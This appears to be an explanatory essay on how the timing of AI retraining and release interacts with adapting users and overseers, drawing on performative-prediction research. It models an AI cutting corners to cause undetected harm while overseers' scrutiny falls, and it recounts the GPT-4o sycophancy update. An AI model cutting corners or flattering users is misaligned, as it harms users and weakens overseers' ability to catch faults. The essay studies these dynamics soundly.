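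Under the paper's conditions, retraining every round and waiting between retrainings both lead to a state in which people have stopped reacting and the model is the best one for the resulting data. The number of rounds needed to get within a distance x of that state is proportional to log(1/x) when retraining every round and to log²(1/x) when waiting. Waiting is therefore unnecessary for reaching that state and, by these guarantees, slower.

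The conditions are stricter than for people who react immediately, because a population with memory can carry one model's effect into the next round. In an example where the outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (current forecast), retraining every round converges only if ε is below 1/2. At 0.6, each change in the forecast is 20% larger than the last. The conditions are also stricter than necessary in some cases. They don't cover the human in the scrutiny game, who keeps 90% of an old habit each day, even though daily releases converge there.

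Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants. One reacted to the current model, one to the previous model, and one to the model before that. In every setting they tried, the model converged sooner when it was retrained every round than when they waited three rounds, but waiting used fewer retrainings when reactions were weak or moderate. In those settings, the model's accuracy was high long before the model stopped changing, so a developer couldn't conclude from high accuracy alone that it had converged.

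*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares releasing a new model after every data point, called greedy deployment, with training on many data points before each release, called lazy deployment. In the paper's setting, where people react immediately and fully, lazy deployment reaches the stable point with far fewer releases than greedy deployment.

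In their experiments, greedy deployment did better when people reacted weakly and lazy deployment did better when they reacted strongly. In one experiment, a developer announced an estimate θ of an average, and the average then moved to 10 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the reaction. The stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 for ε = 0.2 but 100 for ε = 0.9. When the reaction is strong, the average moves almost as far as the estimate does, so small steps make little progress.

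That reaction reinforces the model's move, but an overseer's reaction opposes it. When overseers in the scrutiny game react immediately, more corner-cutting brings more scrutiny, which then reduces corner-cutting. Small greedy steps follow the slope 2a − 1 and settle quickly, whereas fully trained lazy releases can alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. The finding that strong reactions favour lazy deployment may therefore not hold for oversight.

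Later papers relax the assumption that data depend only on the current model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives guarantees for both schedules when the stable point itself moves. The bound on lazy deployment's excess loss includes the sum of those movements, and collecting more data per release doesn't reduce that sum. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets data depend on the whole history of models, and calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that arose. The alternation between 0.3 and 0.7 isn't stable in this sense, because its average loss for the AI is −0.065 and a constant 0.5 would have had a loss of −0.125 on the same data.

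No schedule works quickly in every case. Perdomo and colleagues guarantee convergence only if εβ/γ, the strength of people's reaction relative to the loss's curvature, is below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once this ratio is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem nobody expects to solve efficiently. In the scrutiny game, the ratio is exactly 1. Plain retraining can fail to settle at that value, but the same paper shows that efficient methods for finding an approximately stable model still exist.

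### Faster retraining can lead to a different stable state

When a game has more than one stable state, the pace of retraining can determine which one the two sides reach. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and many loan applicants who keep adapting to one another. Each lender sets either a moderate or a strict threshold. Applicants who can repay choose whether to spend effort on a stronger application, and strict lenders reject those who don't. Applicants who can't repay either fake their information, which moderate lenders can't detect, or make a real improvement, which is harder than faking.

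A strategy spreads within a group when it pays more than the group's average. Nobody anticipates how anyone else will react. If enough applicants can repay, there are two stable states:

- All lenders are strict, and every applicant who can repay has to make the extra effort.
- All lenders are moderate, applicants who can repay make no extra effort, and the lenders accept the fakes.

Applicants who can't repay end up faking in both states, because in this version of the model strict lenders reject them even if they improve.

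Couto and colleagues then varied how fast lenders adapt relative to applicants. Raising this ratio from 1 to 5 did not move either stable state, but the share of starting points that led to the second state rose from 30% to 52%. Lenders accept the fakes in that state and are worse off than in the first, so retraining faster made the worse outcome more likely for them.

This result follows from two thresholds in the model's equations. With the payoffs used in this test, applicants who can repay stop making the extra effort only once more than 90% of lenders are moderate. When nearly everyone who can't repay is faking, lenders gain from being moderate only while more than 44% of applicants who can repay skip that effort. From a mixed start, more and more applicants make the effort, which shifts the advantage towards strict lenders. If lenders adapt quickly, more than 90% of them can become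 moderate before the advantage has shifted far enough to stop them, and the moderate state then sustains itself.

Couto and colleagues note that this does not entirely fit Zrnic and colleagues' finding that both sides can benefit when the decision-maker updates faster. They suggest that the difference may come from modeling a whole population of lenders. Another possible reason is that the slower side in Zrnic and colleagues' theorems learns to account for the decision-maker's reaction, while these applicants only copy what currently works.

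The model can also cycle in a version where strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who then improve. When most lenders are moderate and most applicants are honest, faking spreads because moderate lenders don't catch it. Lenders then become stricter, so applicants go back to improving. But strict lenders turn away good customers who make no extra effort, so moderate thresholds return and faking spreads again. With the paper's standard payoffs and equal numbers of the two kinds of applicant, the cycles centre on 92% moderate lenders and 20% faking. The equations imply that if lenders adapted four times as fast, small cycles would run twice as quickly but would still continue.

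The speed in this model is a continuous rate, so the 30% and 52% figures aren't results for particular release intervals. A developer who releases large batches could also jump over the boundary between the two states, which a continuous process never does.

### When retraining settles somewhere bad

The outcome can be poor even when the AI and its users have the same incentives. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study this case in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*. The users adapt strategically, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the developer retrains greedily, choosing whatever looks best on current data without trying alternatives to learn from them.

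The system can fail in two ways. It may never try enough alternatives and settle on an outcome worse than the best Nash equilibrium, which has a positive probability of happening in every instance of the formal model. In only some instances, retraining can end in an outcome strictly worse than the one it started from.

The single-step Oversight Game shows how the first failure could arise in oversight. If the AI never asks and the human never oversees, the logs contain no record of what would happen if both did. Retraining on those logs every five hours instead of twice a year doesn't supply the missing information. To get it, the developer would have to make the AI ask occasionally, even when its training data give no reason to.

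People's standards may also drift towards what the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who pick their favourite from several outputs. The developer trains the next version on these picks, and users' preferences then move towards that version's typical output. If the training data consist only of these picks, a kind of output that starts with a large enough advantage eventually displaces all the others. The proof holds for any speed of preference drift, so changing the interval between releases wouldn't prevent this. Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source does prevent it, and the system then reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. For a coding agent, that source could be a set of code changes whose defects are known.

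Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, used a theoretical model and an experiment to study what happens when a company trains each AI model to match the decisions people made with the help of the previous one. The next model is better if people improve on the current model's suggestions, and worse if they make them worse. Quality stops changing when people no longer improve or worsen the suggestions on average, which may happen well short of the best possible decisions.

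In the experiment, 1,408 people each solved ten knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A computer offered them suggestions of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, but they sometimes submitted a solution worse than the suggestion, even though the two were easy to compare. Paying them more for better solutions made no measurable difference. Sühr and colleagues estimated from these results that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value.

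Suppose, for illustration, that people given a model worth U, as a share of the maximum, produce solutions worth 0.46 + 0.5U, and that retraining produces a model worth the same as those solutions. If the first model is worth 0.80, later versions are worth 0.86, 0.89 and so on, approaching 0.92. Four retrainings bring the model within one percentage point of that limit, which takes less than a day on a five-hour cycle and two years on a six-month one. In this example, the interval between releases changes how quickly the models approach the limit but not the limit itself.

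The 92% figure is an estimate, since Sühr and colleagues did not retrain a model on their participants' solutions and deploy it again. They also assume that the company collects enough data between releases to learn people's decisions perfectly, which is harder in five hours than in six months. Neither limitation affects their warning that a company can't tell whether successive releases are improving or getting worse if it scores its model by agreement with its own staff, because the staff's decisions change in response to the model.

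### How long the developer waits before judging a release

So far, each release has responded to recorded behaviour. A developer may instead try several versions and keep the one with the best results, which takes account of whatever part of the overseers' reaction has happened by the time of the comparison. If the human closes 10% of the gap each day and the developer judges each version on its results after N days, the observed share of the reaction is

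ψ = 1 − 0.9^N.

With overseers who have settled between trials, corner-cutting and scrutiny both end up at 1/(2 + ψ).

| Days before judging | Observed share | Corner-cutting and scrutiny | Undetected harm | AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.476 | 0.249 | −0.136 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.397 | 0.239 | −0.161 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.338 | 0.224 | −0.167 |

Longer evaluation windows therefore move the outcome from near the Nash equilibrium towards the AI-led one. Lengthening the window from one day to thirty reduces harm by 10% and scrutiny by 29%. A developer would see this as a success, and so might the overseers, who spend less time checking. An organisation that relied on close checking for another reason, such as catching rare but severe faults, might not notice that scrutiny had fallen.

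The observed share also depends on how the developer summarises a trial. Averaging over all thirty days gives only 0.71, because the average includes the days before overseers had reacted. Using only the last week gives 0.94.

The evaluation window can be longer or shorter than the release interval. A developer who ships every five hours could keep one version with a small group of users for a month, and a developer who ships twice a year could choose between candidates using a two-day test. The evaluation also can't prove that the chosen version is the best. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, that would require comparing it with every alternative after people had reacted to each.

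### Overseers who know the previous model

Every release makes some of the overseers' knowledge obsolete. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the human-AI team less effective, because the new version's behaviour conflicts with what people have learned to expect.

Suppose an old model gets 80 answers in 100 right, and all its errors are of one kind, which the overseer has learned to recognise and correct. The new model gets 90 right. Only 2 of its errors are of the old kind. The other 8 are on questions the old model got right, where the overseer has stopped looking for errors. The AI's error rate has halved, but the team's has risen from 0 to 8 in 100. One measure of the two versions' compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, here 72 out of 80, or 90%.

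Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training objective with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. To apply the penalty, the developer must know which answers are wrong. An overseer's log is a poor guide to this, because when the overseer misses a new error, the log records a success.

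If overseers need two weeks to learn a new version's weak spots, their knowledge is out of date throughout any release that lasts two weeks or less. More frequent releases usually change less, though, so each one adds fewer unfamiliar errors. Splitting the update in the example into eight smaller ones would add one new error per 100 answers each time. Each update would do less harm at once, but the overseer would have to check 100 answers on average to find the first new error, compared with 12 or 13 after the single large update. Small, frequent changes may therefore go unnoticed for longer.

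Later work suggests that people can sometimes never catch up. In Madduri's experiment with muscle-controlled cursors, users adapted less when the decoder changed quickly. An overseer whose agent changes every few hours might similarly give up learning the agent's particular weaknesses and rely on a general level of trust instead.

### Release intervals in practice

According to its announcements, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The intervals were 75, 111 and 73 days. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the year after its May 2024 launch, or about one every ten weeks, according to its account of the model's sycophancy problem. Cursor's intervals are much shorter, with a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

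If overseers closed a tenth of the gap each day, they would complete more than 99.9% of their adjustment in the shortest of the Opus intervals, and the recurrence would predict cautious and careless releases in almost permanent alternation. On Composer's cycle, the same calculation predicts a smooth approach to the resting point. Release dates can't show whether anything like the alternation happens, which would take measurements of scrutiny and missed defects across several releases. There are also reasons to doubt it: new versions differ in ability as well as caution, much of their training takes place in simulated environments, and any records of overseers come from many people over many months.

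The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a release that went wrong because of how its developer used human feedback. According to OpenAI, the update did well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and the old one to others. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement after withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

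This shows the danger of a short evaluation window. A user can enjoy a flattering answer when rating it and think less of the model after a week of similar answers. A longer test might not have caught the problem, though. Complaints came within days of the full release, so it may have mattered more that there were many more users, or that some of them were looking for flattery, than that they had extra time.

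The case provides little evidence about the other effects of the release interval. One update and its withdrawal are too short a sequence to show overshooting or which stable state a longer series would reach. The raters were also judging replies to their own questions, not checking an agent's work for defects. Flattery is visible in the conversation, but a security flaw that a reviewer misses may stay hidden through several releases. By then, going back to the old model would be harder than it was for OpenAI, whose users had been away from the previous version for only a few days.
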